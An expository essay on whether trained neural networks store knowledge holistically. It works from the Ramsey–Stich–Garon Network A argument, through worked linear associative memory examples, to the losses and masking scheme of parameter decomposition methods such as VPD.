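# What a failed parameter decomposition would reveal about holistic weight storage

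## The claim that a network stores everything it knows in the same weights

An artificial neural network is a computer model made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. When the network receives an input, every unit takes on a numerical value, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, often adds a constant of its own (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the simplest design, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* calls a feed forward net, signals run from input units through hidden units to output units. Training starts from random weights. An algorithm such as backpropagation compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples and adjusts all the weights slightly each time to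 reduce the error.

A trained network's activations change with every input, but its weights and biases stay fixed, so whatever it has learned must be stored in them. Connectionism, the movement in cognitive science that took these networks as models of the mind, produced the strong thesis that a network stores everything it knows in the same weights, with no part of the weights holding any one item. This thesis has become easier to test since researchers developed parameter decomposition, a family of methods that try to split trained weights into parts with separate jobs. Success would count against the thesis for the network in question, but it is much less clear what would follow from failure.

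### Networks A and B

The best-known form of the argument comes from philosophy. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) tried to show that networks of a certain kind conflict with the everyday view of belief. Everyday psychology, they argued, treats beliefs as discrete states that have meanings, can be gained or lost individually, and can cause behaviour on one occasion but not on another. They called these assumptions propositional modularity. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. On the everyday view, there is a fact about whether he inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about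 the train, or both.

Older computer models of memory store each proposition separately. In a semantic network, a diagram of labelled nodes and links, each proposition has its own node. A programmer can delete that node without changing the rest, and can check whether a given search reached it.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small neural network, Network A, to do a similar job. It had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They encoded each proposition as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 followed by 00001111. Of the sixteen training propositions, ten were true ("Fish have gills") and six were false ("Fish have fleas"). They trained the network by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. A fully connected network of this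 shape has 68 weights and 5 biases, so 73 numbers were enough to produce all sixteen answers. With the same numbers, the network also responded correctly to "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

Ramsey and colleagues argued that "Dogs have fur" is not stored in any particular place among the network's 73 numbers. Any input brings many weights, biases and hidden units into the computation, and any one weight helps to encode many propositions, so no distinct part or state of the network represents "Dogs have fur" and nothing else. They concluded that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a causal role when the network produced a given answer, because there is no separate representation that could have been active or idle. This is a stronger claim than saying the causal question is hard to answer, since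 they held that it has no answer.

To illustrate the point, Network B was trained in the same way as Network A but with one additional proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would be a single new node. Networks A and B instead had many widespread differences, and the authors saw none that anyone could single out as the seventeenth proposition. They also argued that indefinitely many networks could store "Dogs have fur" without sharing any feature, describable in terms of units and weights, that a scientific law could use. People who believe that dogs have fur would then not form a natural kind, although everyday psychology assumes they do.

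The comparison between Networks A and B is weaker evidence than the paper claims. Two networks can learn exactly the same sixteen propositions and still end up with very different weights if their training runs start from different random values. Widespread differences between A and B may therefore reflect separate training as much as the new proposition, and we can infer little from them about how concentrated the trace of that proposition is within Network B.

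Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then beliefs as ordinarily understood do not exist. They offered no argument that human memory does work that way, and remarked that opponents of connectionism could instead start from the existence of beliefs and conclude that it does not. The networks they meant are ones whose information is widely distributed over weights and biases, whose hidden units have no comfortable symbolic interpretation, and which their builders intend as psychological theories in their own right. They explained "widely distributed" as meaning that nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition within the units, weights and biases. A network therefore belongs to this class only if it has no such isolable parts. Whether any actual trained network does, including Network A, is a factual question that the definition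 does not settle.

### The objection that the code is hidden

Critics objected that a trained network might encode its propositions discretely, even if a casual look at the weights shows no sign of it. Similarly, a computer running a word processor may store pieces of one sentence at scattered addresses, and a person reading out the contents of memory would struggle to say where the sentence is. Someone who knew the system well enough could still erase that sentence and leave every other one intact.

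In their reply (iia), Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument that came close to showing a hidden discrete code to be impossible. They also granted that if someone discovered one, their argument "would be seriously undermined". But they insisted that the critic had to show that such a code was likely, not just conceivable.

This is a reasonable enough rule for a debate, but it leaves the thesis resting on the absence of something its proponents had not looked for. As evidence, they showed the trained weights and the route one input takes through them. They did not remove anything from the network to see which answers changed. Yet the word-processor example already suggests a way to test the thesis, by looking for something in the weights that can be removed so that one item is lost and the others remain. The concession turns a philosophical thesis about what it makes sense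 to ask into an empirical one that a discovery could overturn.

Two further exchanges in the paper narrow the search for individual beliefs to the weights and biases. Some critics proposed that a belief is the pattern of activation on the hidden units. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" produces the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 on the four hidden units, and every proposition has its own point in this four-dimensional space. The paper replies that people hold beliefs for years without using them, whereas an activation pattern exists only while its input is present, and a network has at most one at a time. Other critics suggested that the belief is the lasting disposition to produce the pattern. The paper agrees that dispositions endure, but says that in a network like A the disposition behind one pattern is "functionally inseparable" from the disposition behind another. Since these dispositions depend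 on the weights and biases, this reply repeats the disputed claim about the weights without supporting it. If someone could separate what the weights contribute to one answer from what they contribute to another, the dispositions would be separable too.

### How much sharing the argument needs

The argument conflates superposed storage with holistic storage. In superposed storage, a network stores many items in the same weights, so that each weight helps to hold many of them. Holistic storage is the stronger claim that no part of the weights, however one defines it, makes a separate causal contribution for a given item or task. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich's review of work by the philosopher Andy Clark, describes superposed storage. In networks that have learned to recognise many patterns, many of the same units and weights often play a role in recognising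 different ones, but this does not rule out separate causal contributions.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder did most to make superposition precise. His dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), surveyed what researchers had meant by distributed representation and identified its essence as "multiple contents represented over the same space". In a 1991 paper, summarised in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he defined two items as superposed if the same resources represent both. A representation that extends over many units is therefore not superposed if it shares none of them with any other item.

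Van Gelder added that superposition comes in degrees. A system need not use all its resources for all its contents at once. Each resource can also carry only a limited number of contents, and that number varies. For example, a Hopfield network, an early design for storing memories in connections, can hold only a fraction as many memories as it has units. The degree of superposition also depends on what one counts as a resource and how one measures it.

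How fully Network A superposes its sixteen propositions depends on what counts as the resource. If the resource is the whole set of 73 numbers, all sixteen propositions share it, so their superposition is complete but trivial. If the resource is the single weight, a proposition may use only some of the weights, because an input unit whose value is 0 passes nothing on, whatever the weights on its outgoing connections. The code for "Dogs have fur" contains eight zeros, so 32 of the 64 weights between the input and hidden layers contribute nothing to the response on that input, though they do contribute on other inputs. Each weight that does contribute also serves other propositions, so this is not a discrete code for propositions, but it is far from every weight taking part in every answer. Van Gelder's *Distributed vs. local representation* likewise treats it as standard for one set of weights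 to represent many associations, and lists equipotentiality as a separate notion, which is roughly the idea that any portion of the medium serves an item as well as any other.

According to the holistic claim, a network has no separable mechanisms. A separable mechanism is a part of the weights that does a definite job on some inputs and can be removed on the others without changing the output. Its job need not be to store a proposition. Network A responded correctly to "Cats have legs" without being trained on that sentence, so whatever produced the response may deal with something broader, such as what cats and dogs have in common. Ramsey and colleagues asked only about parts that match single propositions, because everyday psychology requires such parts. A search could find none of these and still find other separable mechanisms.

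*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) defends a view similar to the holistic view of the small networks of 1990, but for the much larger networks of modern machine learning. It argues that the available evidence does not justify a general belief that these networks' units, layers and weights represent individual aspects of what the network models. On this account, the networks' capacity to represent is "largely global", somewhat like that of the Ising model, which physicists use to study magnets. The claim is about what scientists are entitled to believe, so better evidence could change it. Scientists can lack grounds to assign content to the parts without having grounds to think that no part has a separate role.

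### Systems that come apart and systems that do not

Biologists have faced a similar problem for much longer, and philosophers of science have terms for it. The central one is "near decomposability", from Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence and cognitive science. A system is nearly decomposable if each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others over short periods and depends on them only in an aggregate way over long periods. For example, a chemist who studies how two large molecules interact can generally ignore how the atomic nuclei of one act on the nuclei of the other. Near decomposability depends on whether interactions within subsystems outweigh interactions between them, and this too is a matter of degree.

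Simon thought that evolution would favour systems built from stable subassemblies. In his example, a watchmaker who is interrupted loses little work if he builds the watch this way, but has to start again if its thousand parts hold together only once the last is in place. Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering Complexity*, replied that this concerns how complex systems arise, not whether their parts stay separable. Once joined, parts can adapt to one another until none works alone. Simon's argument gives still less reason to expect separable mechanisms in a trained network, because backpropagation adjusts all the weights together rather than assembling the network from finished pieces.

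Bechtel and Richardson described how scientists nevertheless proceed as if the system could be divided into parts. They break an overall activity into simpler operations (decomposition) and look for the parts that perform them (localization). A part can be scattered through the system rather than forming one connected region. The resulting explanations fall into three categories, which *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) illustrates with research on the brain.

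- Simple localization assigns a whole activity to one component. Paul Broca did this in 1861, when he attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex.
- Complex localization divides the activity among several components that pass results forward. Carl Wernicke in 1874 distinguished a variety of language tasks and placed them in different areas.
- In an integrated system the organisation of the whole helps to determine what each part does, through feedback and mutual adjustment, so that nobody can assign the system's behaviour to its parts taken singly. Felleman and van Essen's 1991 model of vision in the macaque has 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all those possible.

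The parts of an integrated system can interact heavily and still have separate roles, so integration alone does not make a system holistic. Bechtel and Richardson called such integrated systems "minimally decomposable". In the macaque's visual system, for example, different regions deal with colour, shape and movement. Showing that the parts of a network interact heavily would therefore not rule out parts with separate roles.

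Connectionist networks do not fit neatly into any of the three categories. *Discovering Complexity* has a chapter on integrated mechanisms but covers interconnected networks separately, in a final part called "Emergent Mechanism". The publisher's description on AbeBooks mentions a newer style of explanation that appeals to interactions between simple components instead of giving each component a function. This is close to what we would expect if the holistic thesis were true. Four years later, Bechtel placed more emphasis on division of labour inside networks, citing a system by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto in which three small networks competed to handle each input. After training, one network located a letter and another identified it. But the designers had built in the separate networks, so the result does not show that an undivided network would divide itself.

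LibreTexts reports an experiment in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained a single network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, worked out how local each hidden unit's function was, and then damaged the units one at a time. Damage to units with more local functions caused more severe and more specific losses. Training can evidently produce parts with fairly distinct roles in a network that nobody divided beforehand. One network trained on one problem cannot show how common this is. Damaging a whole unit also affects every weight attached to it, so the experiment leaves open whether items that share those weights can be separated from one another.

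A failed localization is ambiguous evidence about whether a system has separate components. Bechtel and Richardson distinguished systems whose components differ from the ones the researcher proposed, or lie at another level, from the more radical case of systems that are only minimally decomposable or not decomposable at all. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, adds that a failure often means the researcher has chosen the wrong operations or has not broken them down far enough. Repeated failure should eventually raise doubts about the assumption that the system is decomposable, but Ylikoski denies that existing difficulties in brain research justify treating the brain as an indivisible whole.

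Ramsey and colleagues said that the discovery of a hidden discrete code would count against them. They did not say how thorough a search would have to be before its failure counted in their favour. If researchers try to split a trained network's weights into separable mechanisms and fail, does that support the claim that the network has none?

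## Why shared weights can still hold separable mechanisms

Superposed storage does not imply holistic storage, although Ramsey and colleagues inferred holistic storage from it, at least for propositions. A memory with only four weights shows why the inference fails.

### Two pairs in four weights

A linear associative memory is a matrix of weights that converts one list of numbers, the key, into another, its paired output. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces the standard construction to Kohonen's 1972 work. The weight matrix is the sum of one matrix for each pair, formed by multiplying every number in the output by every number in the key. Each of these matrices has rank one, meaning that it can only produce multiples of one fixed output, whatever the input.

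Let the first key be (1, 1)/√2, with the output (1, 2), and the second key be (1, −1)/√2, with the output (3, −1). Apart from a factor of 1/√2 on every entry, the part for the first pair has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the part for the second pair has the rows (3, −3) and (−1, 1). The memory stores their sum, which has the rows (4, −2) and (1, 3), with the same factor.

To recall an output, the memory multiplies each row by the key, entry by entry, and adds the products. For the first key, the top row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (1 + 3)/2 = 2. For the second key, they give (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (1 − 3)/2 = −1.

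Every weight mixes both pairs. The 4 in the top left corner is 1 from the first pair plus 3 from the second, and the −2 beside it is 1 − 3. Both keys also use all four weights, so setting any single weight to zero spoils both answers. Someone who tested the weights this way might well conclude that the memory is holistic. But removing a whole rank-one part spoils only one answer.

| Removal | Answer to the first key | Answer to the second key |
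|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Top left weight | (−1, 2) | (1, −1) |
| Left column of weights | (−1, 1.5) | (1, −1.5) |
| Part for the first pair | (0, 0) | (3, −1) |
| Part for the second pair | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |

The part for the second pair has no effect on the first key because the two keys are at right angles, which makes its contributions cancel. Its top row adds 3 and subtracts 3, and its bottom row subtracts 1 and adds 1. *Optimizing Large Language Models with Chained LMOs* (2026) gives the general rule that a sum of this kind recalls every output exactly if the keys have length one and are all at right angles to each other. Each part therefore affects the output for only one key, and a researcher can remove it when the input is the other key without changing the output. The memory has two separable mechanisms, although no weight belongs to only one of them.

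If we subtract the four entries of the first part from the four weights, the memory loses one answer and keeps the other. This happens however we describe the memory, so it is not artificial to say that a quarter of the top left weight belongs to the first pair, even though the weight is a single number.

The same arithmetic appears in transformers, the networks behind current language models. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) cites findings that linear associative memories closely approximate the layers where transformers store facts, and *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) treats a whole transformer as a stack of associative memories. But a transformer's keys overlap, so recalling one item also retrieves a little of the others, and this interference makes clean separation harder in large memories.

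### The same weights with different inputs

The right way to split the matrix depends on the inputs it receives as well as on its four weights. For any two directions at right angles, the matrix splits exactly into one part that reads the first direction and one that reads the second. If the directions are the horizontal and vertical axes, the parts are the two columns of the matrix. With the keys used above, removing a column spoils both answers. If the memory only ever received the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the columns would be the right parts, because removing either would lose one answer and leave the other intact. Removing the part that held the first pair under the old keys would then spoil both answers.

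Knowing the keys removes the ambiguity. The part for the first pair must turn the first key into (1, 2) and the second key into (0, 0). The outputs for two keys that point in different directions determine all four entries of a 2×2 matrix, so only one matrix meets both conditions.

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the matrix without regard to its inputs, but the resulting parts do not match the stored pairs. It gives this matrix a unique set of rank-one parts whose reading directions are at right angles to each other, as are their outputs. The stored outputs (1, 2) and (3, −1) are not at right angles. Removing the larger part changes the two answers to about (0.41, 2.11) and (−0.08, −0.41), which destroys most of the second and damages the first. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compares its parameter decomposition method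 to singular value decomposition, but the method allows more parts than the rank of the matrix and groups weights by their effects on the rest of the network.

Now suppose that inputs came equally from all directions in the plane. A part that reads along one direction would be idle only on inputs at exactly right angles to it, and almost no inputs would be. Any two perpendicular reading directions would each pick up, on average, half of the input's squared length. No such split would leave its parts idle more often than any other, so none would stand out as the division into separate jobs. The same four weights that had two separable mechanisms would now have none. Separability therefore depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the weights, so anyone who claims that a network stores its knowledge holistically has to specify which inputs the claim covers.

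In a network with several layers, the inputs to a given matrix depend on the earlier layers, so the network itself partly determines the relevant distribution. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) make use of this in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They point out that a weight matrix generally allows many decompositions and that the weights alone do not show which one the model uses, so their method also draws on activations. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same effect as in the two-pair memory, where weights go unused on an input if they read from directions at right angles to the current activations. They also assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. The holistic thesis denies this, so their method assumes something that its results would have to support.

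The two-pair memory also shows how easily weights can be split. Any two-by-two matrix, even one filled with random numbers, divides into one part per key for any two keys that point in different directions. So a division into as many parts as there are inputs is no evidence that training produced separate mechanisms. A division becomes informative when the network handles many inputs by combining a few parts in different ways, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues look for sets of weights that the network repeatedly uses together on different inputs.

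### Forster and Saidel against Ramsey

Philosophers had a very similar dispute in the 1990s. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) say the argument about Network A assumes that if the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, then every other representation encoded in the same units and connections is active too. They presented a counterexample, which Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over the network.

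The two-pair memory is a counterexample to the same inference. When the first key arrives, all four weights are active and together they encode both pairs, but the part for the second pair contributes nothing to the output. So it makes sense to ask which of two superposed items played a causal role on a given occasion, and here the question has a definite answer. But one very simple network is poor evidence about whether networks trained by backpropagation have parts like these.

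Ramsey replied that the features of Forster and Saidel's model that are causally discrete are not truly distributed, while those that are distributed are not really discrete. (On a separate question, whether networks that store the same belief need share anything a scientific law could use, he was more inclined to agree with them.)

This reply has some merit. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on what researchers mean by the term, mentions that a representation can be distributed in the trivial sense that it is just a rotated version of one that nobody would call distributed. The two-pair memory fits this description. If we rotate the axes to lie along the two keys, the matrix has the rows (1, 3) and (2, −1). The left column is now the first output and the right column is the second, so each weight serves exactly one pair. On this view, the memory was always local,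 but this was hard to see in the original axes.

But rotation does not account for every case. Suppose we keep the same outputs but change the keys to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are not at right angles. The matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, −2.75) produces both outputs exactly. Some weights serve both pairs however we rotate the axes, so this memory is distributed in more than the trivial sense. We can still remove one pair without the other. If we subtract the part with rows (1, −0.75) and (2, −1.5), the memory loses the first pair but still returns (3, −1) for the second key.

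Ramsey could answer that a skewed set of axes would make this memory local as well. That is true, but a similar change of axes would do the same for any linear memory whose items can be separated this way. If such a change is always allowed, "truly distributed" just means "without separable parts", and the claim that truly distributed networks have no discrete parts is true by definition. No successful decomposition could then refute the claim, because it would only show that the network had never been truly distributed.

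Like the 1990 paper's definition of "widely distributed", Ramsey's reply leaves open whether any actual network qualifies, which is what a decomposition would test. The reply also fits badly with the earlier concession about a hidden discrete code. If "distributed" instead means that each weight serves many items, the claim is about actual networks, but both small memories are counterexamples to it as a general rule. So Ramsey's reply can protect a definition from evidence, but not the claim that some trained network stores its knowledge holistically.

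The word "distributed" is part of the trouble. *Superpositional connectionism* (1993) argued that distributed coding alone does not make connectionism distinctive, since classical systems can also break concepts into small features. It also argued that critics had overlooked the role of superposition. Ramsey and his critics were arguing about superposition too, because they disagreed about whether items that share weights can act separately.

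Egan criticised a different step in the original argument, which infers that the representation of a proposition plays no causal role because the network has no discrete substructure for it. This inference holds only if a representation must be a discrete substructure to have effects, and Egan found no argument for that assumption. She compared the case to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which molecular geneticists treat as a single item with a distinct effect even though the chemical structure that realises it may have no discrete role in biochemistry. If she is right, beliefs could be real and separate even in a network whose weights cannot be separated into parts. A failed decomposition would then not be evidence against such beliefs, though it would still be relevant to how the weights store what the network has learned.

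### Parts for computations and parts for propositions

In the two-pair memory, each part holds exactly one stored item. This may not be true of trained networks. Olah distinguishes superposition from composition, in which a network represents something by combining independent features. For example, a network may have one neuron for green and another for square, and represent a green square by activating both. These neurons have separate roles, but the network has no part specific to green squares. Removing the neuron for green would also affect green circles and green triangles.

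A network could handle propositions in the same way. It might have one part that deals with dogs and another that deals with fur, but no part needed only for "Dogs have fur". Such a network would refute the general holistic claim, but not Ramsey and colleagues' narrower claim about single propositions.

Most of the parts that researchers report in language models are of this broader kind. Cao and colleagues found components that detect repeated words, and Bushnaq and colleagues traced how components work together to close brackets and to choose gendered possessive pronouns. A mechanism for closing brackets is used in many sentences on unrelated subjects, and we wouldn't normally call it a belief.

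Some evidence points to finer control. *Optimizing Large Language Models with Chained LMOs* (2026) notes that researchers can edit a factual association in a transformer with a rank-one change to one of its weight matrices. This shows that a small addition to the weights can alter an association, but not that the association occupied a rank-one part before the edit, because researchers can add a new part to a matrix whether or not its existing parts are separable.

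It is also unclear how precisely a part would have to match a proposition. Ramsey and colleagues gave the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Egan pointed out that this cannot be strictly right. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. So if removing a part erased only one proposition and its immediate consequences from a network, the part would be as discrete as everyday psychology reasonably requires, but not if removing it erased everything about dogs.

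The input codes of Networks A and B contain examples of both sizes. Two of the sixteen input units are on only in the propositions about dogs, so the eight weights that lead from them to the hidden units cannot affect any answer about cats or fish. In Network B, two other input units are on only for the added proposition, "Fish have eggs". With standard backpropagation, the eight weights leading from those units would have changed only when the network trained on that proposition, and removing them would not change the other sixteen answers. These weights are an obvious candidate for the discrete trace that Ramsey and colleagues did not find. Depending on the trained values, though, the remaining weights might be enough to produce the network's answer to "Fish have eggs" without them.

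Even this candidate matches a single proposition only because of the inputs. The two units belong to the code for eggs, and "Fish have eggs" is the only one of the seventeen propositions that mentions eggs. If the network were given "Cats have eggs" or "Dogs have eggs", it would use the same eight weights, and they would look like a part that deals with eggs in general.

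## How parameter decomposition works and what counts as failure

We could split the two-pair memory by hand because we knew its keys and outputs. Nobody has a list of these for a trained language model, a network that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A decomposition method therefore has to find the parts while also working out which inputs need them. Bushnaq and colleagues try to do both with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in 2026. They applied it to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, splitting 24 of its weight matrices and leaving out those that convert tokens into activations and back.

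### Splitting the weights

VPD treats each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ

A subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, the product of an output direction U and an input direction V. It scales U by how strongly the incoming activations point along V and adds the result to the matrix's output, as each part of the two-pair memory did. The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and Δ always sum to exactly W. The subcomponents start out random, and gradient descent improves them step by step, as it does the weights of an ordinary network.

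The number of subcomponents, C, may exceed the number of rows and columns in the matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues gave 1,024 subcomponents to some 768-by-768 matrices. A network can store more items than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, and a limit of one subcomponent per dimension would then force unrelated items into the same subcomponent. The exact number matters less, and Bushnaq and colleagues recommend starting with too many because training leaves the surplus ones almost unused.

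A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, estimates which of them the model needs for each input. At every token it gives each of the 38,912 subcomponents a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that all of it must be kept. The values are estimates because measuring them directly would mean running the model with every possible combination of removals. The second network's stated dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model has.

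A network of that size could do some of the language model's work itself, by switching on exactly the right pieces at each token. The way the method removes subcomponents makes this difficult. It multiplies each one by a mask m:

m = g + (1 − g) × r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1

A subcomponent with importance 1 always has a mask of 1, which leaves it unchanged. One with importance 0.3 can have any mask from 0.3 to 1, and one with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. Importance therefore sets only the minimum mask, so an unneeded subcomponent may still be left in. The remainder always has importance 0, so the model has to work whether the remainder is present, absent or halved.

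The method then runs the language model with the masked matrices and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much its output probabilities differ from the original model's. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

### Random and adversarial masks

VPD chooses the values of r in two ways. It draws them at random, and it also uses adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser repeatedly adjusts them to increase the divergence as much as it can. During training, the optimiser takes three steps on each batch of texts and carries its values over to the next batch. To evaluate a finished decomposition, the researchers start the optimiser afresh, let it take more steps and make it use the same values for every text in the batch. Carrying values over and sharing them across texts both make it harder for the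 optimiser to exploit the quirks of a single text.

Random masks are a much weaker test. Suppose 10,000 unneeded subcomponents each shift one output by a tiny amount e, half of them up and half down, so that together they cancel. Random masks will typically shift the output by about 29e, while masks that keep every upward shift and remove every downward one will shift it by 5,000e.

### The five losses

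Training minimises a weighted sum of five quantities, called losses. In the table, D is the KL divergence between the original and masked outputs, n is the number of token positions in a batch (64 texts of 512 tokens, or 32,768), and N is the number of weights in the decomposed matrices. For each subcomponent, s is the sum of gᵖ over all positions in the batch.

| Loss | Formula | Weight in the 2026 run |
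|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | average of D with random r | 0.5 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | largest average of D that the optimiser can find by changing r | 0.5 |
| Importance | (1/n) × sum of gᵖ over all positions and subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | (1/n) × sum of s × log₂(1 + s) over all subcomponents | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | (1/N) × sum of the squared entries of Δ | 10,000,000 |

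The two reconstruction losses push importance values up, because a subcomponent with importance 1 is never removed, and the importance loss pushes them down. The exponent p in the importance loss falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A subcomponent with importance 0.1 therefore adds 0.01 to this loss at the start and about 0.4 at the end, while one with importance 1 adds 1 throughout. Late in training, the loss is close to a count of the subcomponents in use.

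The frequency loss discourages a single subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs, which the importance loss can fail to do. Two such jobs can sometimes fit into one rank-one matrix, for instance if they write to the same output direction. Suppose each job occurs at a quarter of the positions and they never occur together. The importance loss is 0.5 whether one subcomponent does both jobs or two subcomponents do one each. The frequency loss is about 7 for the single subcomponent and 6.5 for the pair, so it favours the split. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident this is the best measure of simplicity, or that any of their other losses is the best choice.

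The remainder loss is weighted so heavily that it made up about 24 of the final total loss of 24.6. The total is therefore a poor guide to whether a decomposition has worked, and researchers have to look at each term separately.

Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, but a mechanism may span several. An optional last step therefore combines subcomponents into larger components when they are needed for the same inputs. It merges two groups if that shortens a description of which groups are needed for each input and how many rank-one subcomponents those groups contain. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used this step because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

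### What changed from the 2025 versions

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each component was a full set of weights, as large as the network itself. APD estimated how much a component mattered on an input by calculating how fast the outputs would change if the weights moved slightly along that component. It then ran the network with only the k highest-scoring components and trained them to reproduce the original output. APD had three losses: the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components, the output error with the top k components, and a penalty on the rank of the active components. The scoring was its weak point, because changing the weights slightly along a component can have a very different effect from removing it. Lee Sharkey,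 who worked on all three versions, gave Filan an example in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. If a model's attention is fixed very firmly on one word, small changes to the weights make no difference, although a large change would.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced the full-size components with rank-one subcomponents, and the scores with learned importance values and random masks. This version (SPD) removed the need to choose k. Each subcomponent had its own tiny importance network, which received only a measure of how strongly the input pointed along V. SPD had four losses: the squared difference from the original weights, the importance loss, and two random reconstruction losses, one with all layers masked together and one with a single layer masked at a time. VPD added the frequency loss, and it added the adversarial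 loss because decompositions trained without adversarial masks could pass the random test and still break under the worst masks. It also made the remainder a part that has to survive masking, merged the two random losses into one that masks a random selection of matrices, and replaced the many small importance networks with one large one.

### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

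Removing all the unneeded components at once and checking that the output stays the same is too weak a test, as Bushnaq and colleagues show with a counterexample. For every input, they include an invented component that gives the right output on that input and has importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. A filler component, equal to the original weights minus all the invented ones, has importance 0 on every input. The components sum to the original weights, only one is needed on each input, and every output is correct. But the invented components are just a lookup table of the network's answers, built without looking inside it, so they don't explain how the network works.

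We can build a lookup table like this for the two-pair memory. The invented part for the first key returns (1, 2) for that key, as it should, but (2, 4) for the second key. The invented part for the second key returns (3, −1) for that key, as it should, but (6, −2) for the first. The filler must return (−6, 2) for the first key and (−2, −4) for the second to correct the totals. The genuine parts return (0, 0) for each other's keys, so they need no filler. The table shows the memory's answer to the first key, which should be (1, 2).

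| What stays in place | Invented parts | Genuine parts |
|---|---|---|
| First part only | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Everything | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| First part and half of the second | (4, 1) | (1, 2) |
| First part and all of the second, no filler | (7, 0) | (1, 2) |
| First part and filler | (−5, 4) | (1, 2) |

The invented parts give the right answer when all the unneeded parts are present and when all of them are absent. They can be detected only by testing the combinations in between, which the masks cover. Braun and colleagues gave an earlier form of the counterexample, in which the invented parts were expert networks for different tasks, unrelated to the original network's weights.

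The rule is harder to satisfy when inputs outnumber dimensions. If the two-pair memory had a third key in the same plane, a part that served only that key would have to return (0, 0) for the other two. Only the zero matrix does that, so an exact lookup table would be impossible. This argument doesn't rule out exact lookup tables in networks with several layers, because later layers can suppress unwanted output.

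If components can be removed in any combination, researchers can also combine explanations. When one set of components accounts for the output on one text and another set does so for a second text, the two sets together should account for the output on both. The invented parts fail this test too, because combining the first and second gives (7, 0).

If two parts always cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so the strict rule counts both as needed. A network with many such pairs would get a high active count even though each pair contributed nothing overall.

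### Can a method that assumes separate mechanisms test for them?

Bushnaq and colleagues call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs, and they accept that a non-modular network can't be divided into separate working parts. Their method assumes modularity and the holistic thesis denies it, so using the method to test the thesis looks circular.

The method is not circular, because its assumption can fail to fit the data. Fitting a straight line to measurements assumes a linear relationship and always produces a line, but the points may lie far from it. Similarly, VPD always returns some set of subcomponents, but whether a few of them are enough to reproduce the output on each input depends on the network. If every part of the weights mattered on every input, VPD could still reproduce the outputs by giving every subcomponent importance 1, so that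 none is removed, but the number of active subcomponents would then be as high as possible. A heavier importance penalty would lower that number only by making the outputs less accurate.

Sharkey described a network of this kind to Filan. In many networks, a unit passes on its input if that input is above zero, and outputs zero otherwise. If every unit in a three-layer network always received an input above zero, each layer would do the same linear calculation every time. Almost every input to the network would use all of each layer, so there would be no shorter description than the three layers themselves. A good method should leave them whole. Sharkey added that such a network would not be very useful, because a single linear calculation could replace it. The example shows that parameter decomposition can give a negative answer, but it doesn't show that this would ever happen for a network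 that does something difficult.

The answer also depends on the inputs, as it did with the two-pair memory. Filan compared the problem to taking a car apart. The steering wheel and speedometer are both used whenever someone drives, so a decomposition based only on ordinary driving might treat them as one mechanism. A mechanic who tests the speedometer on a treadmill could tell them apart. Sharkey agreed that the data has to include cases in which the mechanisms operate separately. A negative result on a narrow set of texts may therefore have more to do with the choice of texts than with the network.

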